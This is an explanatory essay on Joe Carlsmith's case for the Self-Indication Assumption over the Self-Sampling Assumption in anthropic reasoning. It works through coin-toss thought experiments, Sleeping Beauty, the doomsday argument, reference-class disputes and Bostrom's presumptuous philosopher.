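# Joe Carlsmith's case for the Self-Indication Assumption over the Self-Sampling Assumption

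## The two rules and how each one updates

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about what the world is like, and who in it you are, given that you exist with the evidence you have. It becomes difficult when rival hypotheses imply different numbers of people. Two well-known rules differ on whether your existence counts in favour of a theory that implies, say, a thousand times as many people as its rival. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) weights each possible world by the number of people in it who share your evidence. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) weights each possible world by those people's share of some wider group, called the reference class.

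In autumn 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) over the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) in four linked essays titled "SIA > SSA". He posted them on his blog, Hands and Cities, and on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum. The first essay sets out the rules, the second attacks SSA, the third deals with betting and the fourth answers objections to SIA. The first chapter of his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022), reworks the essays into a more careful statement.

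Carlsmith takes much of his material from Nick Bostrom, whose book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) named both rules and supplied many of the thought experiments. Bostrom defends a version of SSA, whereas Carlsmith uses the same material to argue against it. Carlsmith also draws heavily on the researcher Katja Grace. In a 2010 post on her honours thesis, *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace described SIA as making a world's probability proportional to the number of people in it "who you could be", and SSA as making it proportional to the fraction of people who you could be. Carlsmith's formulas closely resemble hers.

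### Worlds, people and evidence

An objective world is a complete account of what exists and happens that doesn't specify which person you are. A centred world is an objective world together with one person and one time in it. "The coin landed tails" is a claim about the objective world, and adding "and I am the person in room 7" also places you within it.

Your epistemic situation is all the evidence you have at a given time, including your apparent memories and how things look and feel to you. An exact physical copy of you would share it. You could also be in the same epistemic situation twice, if someone gave you the experience of drinking tea, wiped your memory and then repeated the experience exactly. For this reason Carlsmith applies both rules to person-moments (a person at one time) rather than to whole lives. He wants doubt about whether you are Bob now or Bob later to work just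 like doubt about whether you are Bob or Sam. Ten minutes of someone's experience count ten times as much as one minute. The distinction makes no difference in most of the cases below, so the word "people" is accurate enough for them.

Only SSA needs a reference class, which is the set of observers from which it treats you as a random draw. The class can include observers you know you are not. There is no agreed account of who belongs in it, but in the coin tosses that follow, it is everyone God creates unless otherwise noted.

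For any objective world W, let n(W) be the number of people in your epistemic situation and r(W) the number of people in the reference class. Start from a prior, the probability W had before any anthropic step. Then:

- SIA: weight of W = prior(W) × n(W)
- SSA: weight of W = prior(W) × n(W) / r(W)

You divide each world's weight by the sum of all the weights to get your new credence in that world. You then split that credence equally among the people in that world who, for all you know, are you.

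That last step relies on a principle of indifference that Carlsmith adapts from the philosopher Adam Elga. Under this principle, two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they share an objective world and centre on people in the same epistemic situation. If God makes ten exact copies of you in ten numbered rooms and you cannot see the numbers, you should give each room 10%. Anyone who gave 13% to room 1 and 52% to room 2 would need a reason. Carlsmith grants that the principle is controversial, but both rules rely on it, so it isn't a reason to prefer either one. It also applies only within one objective world, whereas the two rules disagree about how to divide credence between worlds with different populations.

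### Three coin tosses

Carlsmith opens with a case he thinks is among the worst for the Self-Indication Assumption. In God's extreme coin toss, you wake up alone in a white room and learn that God tossed a fair coin. God created one person in a room like this if it landed heads, and a million if it landed tails. Carlsmith asks how confident you should be that it landed heads.

Under SIA, the prior odds of heads to tails go from 1:1 to 1:1,000,000, because n is 1 if heads and a million if tails. The probability of heads is then 1/1,000,001. Under SSA, n/r is 1 in both worlds because everyone in each is in your situation, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Most people find SIA's answer alarming, and more so when a real scientific question replaces the coin.

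The two rules agree in the second case. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people whichever way it lands. If heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones; if tails, all ten get red. You see that your jacket is red. Under SIA, the odds of heads to tails are 1:10, since there is one red-jacketed person if heads and there are ten if tails. Under SSA, they are 1/10 to 10/10, which is also 1:10. The probability of heads is therefore 1/11 under both rules. The remaining 10/11 is split equally among the ten people in the tails world, so you give probability 1/11 to being each of the eleven red-jacketed people across the two worlds.

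In another version of the case, chimpanzees replace the people in blue jackets. If the coin lands heads, God creates one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle; if tails, ten people in white rooms. You wake up as a human in a white room. SIA again gives heads a probability of 1/11, because it doesn't count the chimpanzees, which are not in your epistemic situation. SSA also gives 1/11 if the reference class includes chimpanzees, since humans are then a tenth of the class if heads and all of it if tails. If the class excludes chimpanzees, humans are all of it either way, and SSA gives 1/2.

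The number of animals also matters. If the heads world contained 99 chimpanzees and all of them were in the reference class, SSA would give heads a probability of 1/101. So before using SSA to calculate a probability, someone has to decide whether you "could have been" a chimpanzee, in whatever sense would make it surprising that you are not one. Carlsmith does not insist that this be a deep metaphysical possibility, but there must be some sense in which you could have been a chimpanzee, or the surprise has no basis.

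Carlsmith offers a picture for each rule. In the SIA picture, God has a hat full of possible people in your epistemic situation and draws as many as the world will contain. The more he draws, the more likely he is to draw you. In the SSA picture, God was going to create you in any world with someone in your situation, and he then made you a random member of the reference class. Bostrom says explicitly that SSA involves no such mechanism and is only a way of assigning credences. Carlsmith replies that it is then unclear why credences assigned that way should track the truth.

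Carlsmith admits that his own picture is not much better. If the hat holds infinitely many people, it makes little sense to speak of the chance that a finite number of draws picks you. An alternative is to treat yourself as a random pick from everyone in your situation who might exist, weighted by how likely each is to exist. But the result changes those weights, so the calculation may have to be repeated indefinitely. With one person if heads and two if tails, the first pass gives heads a probability of 1/3. Each tails person now seems twice as likely to exist as the heads person, so a second pass gives 1/5, a third 1/9, and so on towards certainty of tails. One can stipulate a single pass, but the picture gives no reason to stop there. Carlsmith responds by treating the pictures as aids to intuition and using the arithmetic to define the rules.

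### Why the prior has to move

In the jacket case, seeing that your jacket is red should lower your credence in heads from 1/2, because red is ten times as likely on tails as on heads. Suppose the lights are off, so you cannot yet see your jacket. You might be any of twenty people, ten in each world, and each possibility deserves a credence of 1/20. When the lights come on and you see red, you can rule out the nine blue-jacketed people in the heads world. One heads person and ten tails people remain, still equally likely, which gives heads 1/11. A sceptic who stayed at 1/2 would be ignoring this evidence, and would have to raise their credence in being the one remaining heads person from 5% to 50% while leaving each tails person at 5%.

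The thesis specifies the prior more exactly than the essays do. Carlsmith takes this prior to be the result of updating a more basic one on all your evidence that does not say who you are. If your situation is X, you first update on the fact that someone is in X, then use SIA or SSA to update on the fact that *you* are. In the jacket case, someone has a red jacket whichever way the coin lands, so the first step leaves the odds at 1:1 and any change in them comes from the second. Nobody needs to have ever held this prior, and it may even leave out the fact that you exist.

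Some philosophers do stay at 1/2; Carlsmith lists Joseph Halpern, Christopher Meacham and Radford Neal. Neal's view is the most instructive, because it often comes close to SIA by different reasoning. According to Grace's post, a world gains probability in proportion to the chance that at least one person in it has exactly your experiences. Suppose God creates one person if heads and two if tails, and gives each person, independently, one of k equally likely sets of incidental details (an itch, a crease in a sleeve). The chance that someone has your details is 1/k if heads and 2/k − 1/k² if tails. The probability of heads is then 1/(3 − 1/k), which is 1/2 when k is 1, 2/5 when k is 2, and very nearly 1/3 when k is large. SIA gives 1/3 and SSA gives 1/2 whatever k is.

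It is odd for the answer to depend on how many kinds of itch there are. Bostrom worries about a more serious difficulty. If the universe is big enough, every possible observation is made by someone, even if only by an observer produced by a random fluctuation. "Someone observes this" is then certain on every theory, so it can't favour any of them. To learn from a telescope in such a universe, you need a rule that takes into account how common observations like yours are.

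SSA was meant to be such a rule, which is why it cannot use the most natural reference class, the minimal one, which contains only people in your epistemic situation. That class avoids the question of whether to count chimpanzees, but it makes r equal to n. So n/r is 1 in every world that contains anyone like you, and SSA leaves the relative probabilities of those worlds unchanged. In the jacket case, it gives 1/2 again, which is the sceptic's mistake. SSA therefore needs a class that includes people you know you are not, and a way to decide which ones. SIA can consider only people in your situation because it uses their number rather than their share of a reference class.

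### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem, the best known in this area, has the same structure, with times in place of people. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, altering her memories in between so that she cannot tell the two awakenings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

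Heads gives one person-moment in Beauty's situation and tails gives two. SIA therefore puts heads at 1/3, the thirder answer. SSA puts it at 1/2, the halfer answer, provided the reference class contains only these awakenings. If the class also includes ten moments from the lives of people watching the experiment, the share of it in Beauty's situation is 1/11 if heads and 2/12 if tails, which lowers SSA's probability of heads to 6/17, or about 35%. SSA therefore gives the halfer answer only with some reference classes. Someone can also be a halfer without relying on SSA, by holding that waking up taught Beauty nothing.

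### SIA without a reference class

Bostrom presents SIA in another form, as an extra assumption added to SSA, which says that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Carlsmith calls this version R-SIA, for reference-class SIA. It multiplies each world's prior by r. SSA then multiplies by n/r, so the r cancels and only n is left.

In the chimpanzee case, the choice of reference class cancels out, and heads gets a probability of 1/11 whether or not chimpanzees count. If they count, the heads and tails worlds both have ten members of the class, so R-SIA leaves the odds of heads to tails at 1:1 and SSA then moves them to 1:10. If they don't count, R-SIA moves the odds to 1:10 and SSA leaves them there.

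The two versions always agree, but Carlsmith objects that the combined version makes SIA look like a patch. You first raise your credence in worlds with many observers, then lower it according to how few of them are like you, and the two shifts happen to cancel. People often describe the way SIA blocks the doomsday argument (that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be improbably early) in these terms. Carlsmith's version has no first shift to undo, and it drops the reference class altogether rather than letting you choose any one you like.

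This seems right, but "people in your epistemic situation" is also a class that needs boundaries. Whether it includes a brain in a vat that receives the same signals as yours, or a computer program, could change what SIA implies about your own nature. Carlsmith settles part of this by stipulating that exact physical copies count, and concedes that a different theory of evidence could alter the analysis. His defence is that SSA requires counting the same people, because n appears in both formulas, so SSA has all the same difficulties about n as well as its own about r.

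The plainer version also makes clear that SIA favours worlds with more people who might be you, and not, as a common slogan has it, worlds with more observers. If you can see that your jacket is red, a hypothesis gains nothing by adding a billion people in blue jackets, or chimpanzees, or aliens who can tell that they are not on Earth. Extra observers make a hypothesis more probable only to the extent that, given your evidence, you might be one of them. In the white room, you might be any of the million people. Cosmology can come uncomfortably close to that case, because knowing that you are on Earth may not tell you which of many Earth-like places you are in. SIA can then lead to the position of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who is nearly certain of a cosmological theory only because it implies more observers.

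## The case against the Self-Sampling Assumption

### The doomsday argument

SSA can lead to conclusions as presumptuous as SIA's, and its best-known extreme conclusion is a forecast of human extinction. Carlsmith sets up this doomsday argument with two hypotheses. Humanity dies out after about 200 billion people have lived under "doom soon", but lasts long enough for 200 trillion under "doom later". In his example, you have studied nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, and you give doom soon a probability of 10%.

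If SSA's reference class is all humans, its size, r, is a thousand times larger on doom later than on doom soon. The number of people in your epistemic situation, n, is the same on both hypotheses, because the extra people in the long future would know they were living in it. The odds of doom soon to doom later therefore rise from 1:9 to 1,000:9, and the probability of early extinction rises from 10% to about 99%, even though you have learned nothing new about bombs or viruses. Under SIA only n matters, so the probability stays at 10%.

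Most versions of the argument rely on your birth rank, meaning your place in the order of human births. Carlsmith thinks birth rank is unnecessary, because the argument depends only on how many people in the reference class are not in your situation.

That also suggests that SSA could avoid the conclusion by changing who is in the class. Suppose the universe contains 200 quadrillion aliens on either hypothesis, and the class includes them. An extra 200 trillion humans then enlarges the class by only a tenth of a percent, and the probability of doom soon barely moves from 10%. Bostrom has shown interest in excluding some observers instead. If the people of the long future would all be brain emulations (human minds running on computers), and emulations are not in the class, a long future doesn't enlarge it. Carlsmith objects that choosing a class because it avoids the conclusion is ad hoc.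 Including aliens also raises another problem, because with enough observers in the class who are definitely not you, SSA begins to favour theories with more people like you, just as SIA does.

One LessWrong reader found the doomsday argument obvious and said that if SIA gets rid of it, that is a reason to keep SSA. The argument won't persuade someone who already accepts its conclusion to reject SSA. Carlsmith uses it mainly to show that SSA is no more modest than SIA, and he relies more on cases where the conclusion is harder to accept.

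### A fair coin and a rolling boulder

You wake up in a red jacket. God tells you that you are the only person he has created so far, and that he is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will create nobody else; if tails, he will create a million people in blue jackets. Carlsmith adapts this case from Bostrom and calls it the red-jacketed high-roller. (His printed set-up has heads and tails reversed, but his reasoning fits this version.)

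You are the only member of the reference class if the coin lands heads, but one of 1,000,001 members if it lands tails. Under SSA, you should therefore be almost certain that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. Under SIA, the probability is 1/2, because there is one person in your situation either way.

SIA also gives an extreme verdict about a fair coin. In God's extreme coin toss, you wake in a white room and become nearly certain that the coin landed tails. Carlsmith's defence is that in the white room you learned something from existing, whereas the high-roller exists before the toss and will go on existing whatever happens. A supporter of SSA has to say that the high-roller learned they are not one of the blue-jacketed people, who may never exist.

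The philosopher John Leslie, who defends the doomsday argument, has another reply to cases like this. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom imagines a serpent telling Eve that she needn't worry about pregnancy. If she conceived, she would be among the first two of billions of people, so under SSA the risk is less than one in a billion. Leslie answered that SSA works smoothly only if the relevant parts of the future are already as good as determined, which would exempt a truly random coin toss. Bostrom disagrees, and adds that we can judge SSA by what it would imply if we knew the world was deterministic. Eve's confidence seems hardly more sensible in that world.

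In the even stranger case "Save the puppy", you wake up in a red jacket, alone except for a puppy in the path of a rolling boulder. You can't reach the puppy, but a button beside you would create a trillion people in blue jackets. You firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. Suppose the ordinary chance of a swerve is one in a million. You are the only person in your reference class if the boulder swerves, but one of about a trillion if it doesn't. SSA therefore turns odds of about a million to one against a swerve into odds of about a million to one in favour.

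The best reply comes from Bostrom, who discusses a similar case. Adam and Eve resolve to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The prior chance of a deer is one in ten thousand, yet under SSA Adam can be confident that one will come. Bostrom denies that this gives Adam any magical power. Adam's resolution is evidence that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but neither causes what it indicates. If anyone had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come. Adam would have been rational but wrong, because he didn't know, as we do, that billions of people came after him.

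This removes the magic, but Adam should still expect his deer, and Carlsmith finds that expectation absurd. He uses the term "evidential telekinesis" in his thesis, and works out in a footnote what follows for action. Evidential decision theory recommends whichever act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, so someone who combined it with SSA would pay, say, $100 for access to the button. On causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its effects, the button is worthless, but once you have made the resolution you should still expect the puppy to live. Carlsmith does not object to treating choices as evidence about things they don't cause. He would tell you to press the button if a near-infallible predictor had shielded the puppy if and only if you were going to press it. But there is no such connection between your resolution and the boulder. Bostrom himself found the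 remaining consequences repugnant enough to look for a more general theory, though Leslie is willing to accept them.

SIA favours worlds with more people like you, so you might try the same trick with copies of yourself. Suppose a machine will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if and only if the boulder swerves. You switch it on and prepare to enter a similar room yourself. Before you go in, the number of people in your situation is the same either way, so under SIA you should expect the puppy to die. Once inside, you might be any of the copies, so with the same one-in-a-million prior that the boulder swerves, you should put the odds that the puppy lived at about a million to one in favour.

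Carlsmith compares this to Sleeping Beauty, who under SIA gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, 1/3 when she wakes, and 1/2 again on Wednesday, once the experiment is over. If only one person leaves the white rooms, that person should go back to expecting a dead puppy. If everyone leaves, you will probably walk out confident and find that you were wrong. He likens your position to being the number 672, drawn from a bucket of a thousand numbers, and having to guess how many draws there were. It is reasonable to guess "many", though if there was only one draw, that guess would be wrong whichever number was drawn.

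You could leave yourself a note saying that the puppy is almost certainly dead. The note would help you in the likely case, but if the boulder did swerve, it would mislead a trillion copies of you, so whether to write it depends on whose beliefs you care about. Carlsmith admits that this is not entirely innocuous. He thinks it is less bad because under SIA you never expect the trick to work beforehand, so you have little reason to seek out the machine. That is a real difference, but you still knowingly enter a room where you will become confident of something you now think is false.

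### Who belongs in the reference class?

Each of these verdicts against SSA holds only if the reference class includes the blue-jacketed people and excludes the puppy. If puppies counted, the fact that you are not the puppy would be some evidence that the puppy isn't real.

Carlsmith's deeper complaint is that nothing seems to make one reference class the right one. He imagines a class containing himself, Winston Churchill, the 47 pigs that acted in the film *Babe*, five distant aliens and a King of France who never existed. If SSA used that class, he should have expected to be a pig. The class is arbitrary, but it is hard to find one that isn't. The minimal class, which contains only people in your epistemic situation, is a natural choice, but with it SSA gives the wrong answer in the coin toss with equal numbers of people. Carlsmith thinks SSA is most attractive with the maximal class,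 which contains all observer-moments, even though this class brings back the doomsday argument and the boulder. One can still ask why the class stops at observers. Knowing that you are not an electron is no reason to exclude electrons, because the class is meant to include things you know you are not.

Between those extremes, one could choose a reference class of humans, primates, or anything of roughly human intelligence. One could also appeal to metaphysical essences and say that you could never have been a pig. Predictions about the cosmos would then depend on whether your essence allows you to be a brain emulation. Bostrom avoids appealing to essences, and Carlsmith agrees with that choice.

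Bostrom's main defence is that choosing a reference class is like choosing a Bayesian prior. Rational people can start from different priors and still converge when the evidence is strong. Similarly, almost any reasonable class might support the conclusion that our scientific observations are generally reliable, while only a few support doomsday. Carlsmith thinks this helps, but he still counts a second subjective ingredient as a serious disadvantage when nobody can say what it represents. This seems fair, since a prior at least represents how plausible a hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

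Another LessWrong reader pointed out that SIA still requires a judgement about who shares your epistemic situation, though SSA requires the same one. The essay *Anthropics without Reference Classes* goes further, and objects more to the idea of sampling from a set of observers at all than to the arbitrariness of the reference class.

### Changing the class when the lights come on

Bostrom avoids the doomsday argument and the boulder by letting your reference class change as you learn things. He sets this out in *Observation Selection Theory*, the next chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, with a thought experiment in which a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard; if tails, only a person with a black beard. Each person spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when they can see their beard in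 a mirror. Each hour counts as one observer-moment per person.

Suppose you find that your beard is black. If all observer-moments are in one class, moments of knowing you have a black beard make up a quarter of the class if heads and half if tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. The doomsday argument relies on the same kind of shift towards fewer people. Bostrom's alternative puts the moments in the dark in one class, those of people who know their beard is black in another, and those of people who know it is white in a third. Each class then contains only people in the same situation, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 both in the dark and after you see a black beard.

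This looks like a refusal to learn from evidence. In the dark, you would have said that heads had a probability of 1/3 given that your beard was black. Bostrom replies that you lose information as well as gain it when the lights come on. You no longer know "I am now in the dark about my beard", so your new evidence isn't just your old evidence plus the colour. He claims only that this permits you to change the reference class, so anyone willing to accept the boulder result can keep the universal one. Carlsmith answers that we lose information of this kind all the time. When the clock moves to 7:01, you can no longer correctly think "it is now 7:00", but nobody thinks this lets you ignore what else you have learned.

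Carlsmith also objects that the move fails by Bostrom's own standards. In a version of the equal-numbers coin toss with a million people, everyone wears a red jacket if the coin lands heads, and one person wears red and the rest wear blue if it lands tails. Bostrom agrees that if you see that your jacket is red, you should be very confident of heads, since he wants SSA to allow this kind of learning in a very big universe. But if your reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, everyone in it has the same evidence as you on either outcome, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom needs a wider class to get the right answer, but that brings back the doomsday argument.

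Bostrom could use a wide reference class when the population is fixed and a narrow one when it varies. *Observation Selection Theory* does say that trouble arises only when the hypotheses differ about how many observers there are. But then adding one blue-jacketed person to the tails world would drop the probability of heads from near certainty to 1/2. Carlsmith doubts that Bostrom would use different classes for two such similar cases, but cannot see how else to read him.

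### Killing, bells and never existing

In another argument, Carlsmith keeps the reference class fixed and asks whether it matters that certain people existed and then died. He adapts a pair of cases from Stuart Armstrong (2009).

In one case, God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, whichever way a fair coin lands. After an hour, he kills the people in blue if the coin landed heads and the person in red if it landed tails. (The 2021 essay reversed the killings, and the thesis corrects this.) He then rings a bell for the survivors. In the other case, God kills no one and creates one person in a red jacket if the coin lands heads, or nine in blue jackets if it lands tails. In both cases, you end up alive in the dark, and your jacket is red only if the coin landed heads.

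| | Probability of heads under SIA | Probability of heads under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| God kills the others | 10% | 10% |
| God never creates the others | 10% | 50% |

SIA gives heads a 10% probability in both cases, because one person is in your situation if heads and nine are if tails. Under SSA, counting whole people, you start the killing case with a 10% chance of having the red jacket. You had an even chance of surviving whatever your jacket color, so hearing the bell leaves that 10% unchanged. In the other case, everyone who exists is in your situation, so heads stays at 50%. Carlsmith cannot see why it should matter whether the missing people died an hour ago or never lived. There is also a series of intermediate cases between the two, with no obvious place to draw a line. Armstrong later changed his view for reasons to do with decision theory.

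Cian Dorr (2002) made a closely related argument about Sleeping Beauty, and Frank Arntzenius proposed a similar series of cases. Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and if it landed heads, a bell rings an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. On waking, she should give a probability of 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. If the hour passes without a bell, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves three equally likely possibilities and a 1/3 probability of heads. SSA gives the same answer, provided the reference class stays fixed. But if the experimenters let her sleep through Tuesday when the coin lands heads, as in the original problem, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2.

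A halfer might reply that in the original problem Beauty never gave any credence to being awake on that Tuesday, so she has nothing to rule out. But suppose the bell rings after a minute, or even a second. However short the wait, her credence in heads on hearing no bell would be 1/3, yet it would jump to 1/2 if that awakening were removed. It is hard to believe that being awake for one second makes that much difference.

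Some supporters of SSA may welcome this sensitivity to people you know you are not, because adding enough of them brings SSA's answers close to SIA's, as adding onlookers began to do in Sleeping Beauty. Carlsmith finds this kind of defense ad hoc. It also doesn't help in the puppy case, which includes no such people.

### A defence of the minimal class

The most serious challenge from a reader is Jesse Clifton's comment on Carlsmith (2021), *SIA > SSA, part 4*, which defends SSA with the minimal reference class. This version would avoid nearly all of these objections. The doomsday argument fails, there is no reason to expect the boulder to change course, and nobody has to decide whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class.

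Clifton starts from a view of personal identity on which you are just a sequence of experiences. You know that you are one of the sequences in the actual world that fit your evidence, and you have no reason to consider sequences that merely might have existed. He compares this with drawing a ball from an urn that is equally likely to hold 10 balls or 100. After the draw, you would still give each possibility 50%, rather than treat all 110 possible balls as equally likely and conclude that the odds are 10:1 in favour of the urn holding 100. Clifton also cites Builes (2020), who argues for what looks like the same rule from a deflationary view of personal identity, on which there is no deep further fact about being you.

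He accepts that the rule seems to give the wrong answer in the coin toss with equal numbers, and proposes treating this as a "good bullet", Carlsmith's term for an unwelcome result worth accepting in return for a simple theory.

The urn analogy is less neutral than it looks. Someone draws exactly one ball whichever urn it is, so the draw itself is no evidence about which urn it is. SIA and SSA disagree about whether your existence is guaranteed in the same way. The minimal class also has worse consequences than one odd result about a coin toss. In the case where God kills people, it gives you a 10% chance of having the red jacket before the bell. After the bell it gives 50%, because heads and tails both contain survivors in your situation. Your survival therefore makes a red jacket five times as likely, even though the danger was equally great for both colours. Still, Clifton applies one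 rule throughout and accepts what follows, which is more principled than changing the class from case to case.

### Existing no matter what

The essays, though not the thesis, argue that SSA rests on a metaphysical mistake. Suppose God creates one person if a coin lands heads and a million if it lands tails, and it lands tails. Bob reasons that he would have existed either way, so he keeps his credence in heads at 1/2. Alice, in the next room, reasons the same way about herself. They can't both be right, because only one person would have existed if the coin had landed heads, and that person might have been someone else.

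Carlsmith concedes that defenders of SSA have a reply. Bob can say that he does exist, so if the coin did land heads, the world contains him. He need not claim that he would have existed if the coin had landed heads. Carlsmith grants that this reply is somewhat persuasive and does not settle which of the two conditionals matters.

Bostrom gives some weight to the fact that you could never observe your own non-existence. But suppose God will kill 99 of 100 people if a coin lands heads, and only one if it lands tails. If you survive, you should favour tails by 99 to 1, even though you could not have observed your own death.

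The last objection is that SSA favours solipsism, the hypothesis that only you exist. If an ordinary world has 100 billion people in the reference class, SSA multiplies the odds of solipsism by 100 billion. Someone who initially gave it one chance in a billion would end up about 99% sure of it. Similar reasoning counts against the accuracy of your memories, since a real past would contain many more person-moments besides this one. A supporter of SSA can answer by giving solipsism a much lower prior, but then has to defend a precise figure for a hypothesis to which most people never assign one. In the thesis, Carlsmith doubts that this objection adds much to his others.

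## The presumptuous philosopher and the search for a better theory

The objections to SSA would matter less if SIA had a fatal flaw of its own, and many people think Nick Bostrom found one. In his case of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists have narrowed the search for a fundamental theory to two candidates, T1 and T2. Both imply a finite universe, with a trillion trillion observers on T1 and a trillion trillion trillion on T2. The evidence favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because T2 has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore already about a trillion times as likely to be true.

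The philosopher has done no cosmology and relies only on the fact that she exists. Carlsmith, following Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, makes her look worse by supposing that the evidence favours T1 by a thousand to one. Under SIA the odds are still a billion to one for T2, so she bets on T2 in the next experiment and loses. The evidence now favours T1 by a million to one, but the odds under SIA are still a million to one for T2, and she mortgages her house to bet again.

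Carlsmith agrees that this is a very bad result. Anyone inventing a theory can multiply its population a trillionfold with a few words, and it seems wrong that this should change our beliefs about physics. But he thinks Bostrom and others have treated this one case as if it settled the matter.

### Three corrections and a sphere

Carlsmith makes three minor corrections to the case. First, the extra observers on T2 have to be people you might be, for all you know. Second, nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who gave SIA 90% and SSA 10% might, on a simple way of mixing the two, end up with about 90% on T2 and 10% on T1 once the evidence favoured T1. That is confident, but nothing like a billion to one. Third, the story in which the philosopher loses her bets assumes that SIA is wrong. If SIA is right, her existence is strong evidence for T2, and she will almost certainly not lose. The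 story is like one in which someone bets that Bob won't win the lottery and loses twice in a row. If the philosopher does lose the first bet, she should start to doubt her theory.

Carlsmith doesn't think these corrections remove the problem. His main reply is that SSA has the same problem, which he shows by changing what the philosopher knows about her location. Suppose that on both theories Earth sits at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and the sphere is larger on T2 and contains more observers. Everyone away from the centre can tell they are not on Earth. Both theories then have the same number of people in your epistemic situation, so under SIA you wait for the experiment. Under SSA, if the reference class includes the distant observers, people like you are a much smaller fraction of it on T2. With Bostrom's numbers, you should favour T1 by about a trillion to one before anyone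 runs the experiment. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out the parallel.

This means supporters of SSA can't use presumptuousness as a reason to prefer SSA. But it doesn't make SIA's original verdict more believable, and a third theory might avoid both results.

### A bullet worth biting?

Carlsmith's case for tolerating the verdict relies on a comparison with population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. If you value a population by adding up the welfare in it, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Some have tried to avoid it by denying that "better than" is a consistent ordering, or by adopting theories on which it can be better to create people in torment than to create many mildly happy ones. There are also proofs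 that anyone who rejects the conclusion must accept something else that is hard to believe.

Others think the conclusion is a "good bullet", worth accepting for the sake of a simple theory. Carlsmith takes no position on whether they are right, but suspects that the presumptuous philosopher might be a good bullet too. The two cases have a similar structure. In the first, many small amounts of welfare add up to a large total, and in the second, many people's low prior probabilities of existing add up to a high probability for their world. Grace suggested to him that both theories also take seriously people who might never have existed, whom actual people may be inclined to overlook.

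The comparison with population ethics is only as strong as the claim that the alternatives to SIA are worse. The proofs in population ethics cover every theory that meets certain conditions, but Carlsmith has compared SIA in detail with only one rival. He acknowledges this, and says only that we should be willing to consider accepting SIA's verdict.

### From one third to near certainty

A stronger argument begins with Sleeping Beauty. Thirders say the probability of heads is one third when Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. If she instead wakes N times on tails, the same reasoning gives heads a probability of 1/(N + 1), which is about one in a trillion when N is a trillion. The reasoning doesn't stop applying at any point between two and a trillion wakings, so a thirder has to become nearly certain that a fair coin landed tails. Carlsmith regards the presumptuous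 philosopher as this case with physics in place of the coin.

Dorr's bell argument extends in the same way if Beauty wakes N times whether the coin lands heads or tails, and not hearing the bell rules out all but one of the heads wakings. To resist this extension, you would have to let each extra waking count for less than the one before, even though Beauty can't tell them apart.

This is why Carlsmith doubts that anyone will find "Anthropic Theory X", a theory better than both SIA and SSA. Nick Beckstead suggested the name, after Derek Parfit's "Theory X", the satisfactory theory of population ethics that Parfit hoped to find. Beckstead also pointed out that anthropics has no impossibility proofs like those in population ethics. Carlsmith replies that such proofs may not be far off. Any new theory has to give an answer in Sleeping Beauty, and the plausible answers are one half and one third.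 A theory that gives one third seems bound to be presumptuous when the numbers grow. Carlsmith would like a theory that gives the thirder answer for coins without such drastic effects in cosmology, but he can't see how it would distinguish the two cases.

The source of the prior may matter. A coin has a known chance of landing heads, while the prior for a cosmological theory comes from a lot of evidence and judgement. Stuart Armstrong, whose killing case Carlsmith adapted to argue against SSA, thinks the philosopher's error lies in the prior. He argues that SIA is ordinary Bayesian updating on your own existence, at least where no one else shares your exact situation, and that its effect on the expected population depends on the prior.

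Suppose you start out evenly divided between life on all of a trillion planets and life on exactly one. Finding yourself on a particular planet then favours the first hypothesis by a trillion to one. But "exactly one" comprises a trillion hypotheses, one for each planet, which share half the prior. Suppose instead that each planet independently has an even chance of life. The expected number of inhabited planets is then 500 billion, and learning that yours is inhabited raises it by half a planet. The expected number can also fall. In Armstrong's third example, one theory implies about a million inhabited worlds, all with oxygen and water like ours, while the other implies a hundred billion inhabited worlds of every kind. The first theory makes life on our world more likely, so finding life here lowers the expected number of inhabited worlds from roughly fifty billion to ten billion.

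That last example fits Carlsmith's version of SIA, because he counts only people who might be you, and the first theory has more of them. It is less clear that Armstrong has found an error in the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Bostrom stipulates that all the other evidence supports T1 and T2 equally. A coin can guarantee such even odds, and SIA still gives a trillion to one. Armstrong adds that even a factor of a trillion trillion trillion amounts to only about 120 bits of information, far less than we have gathered by observing the universe. But most of those observations don't help us choose between two theories that both fit them. His argument also sets aside cases with exact duplicates, which are common in very large universes. So the reasoning about coins seems to apply to cosmology too. But Armstrong gives a good reason to distrust the even odds usually assumed, and real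 theories will seldom be as evenly balanced as Bostrom's.

### Hidden copies and infinite worlds

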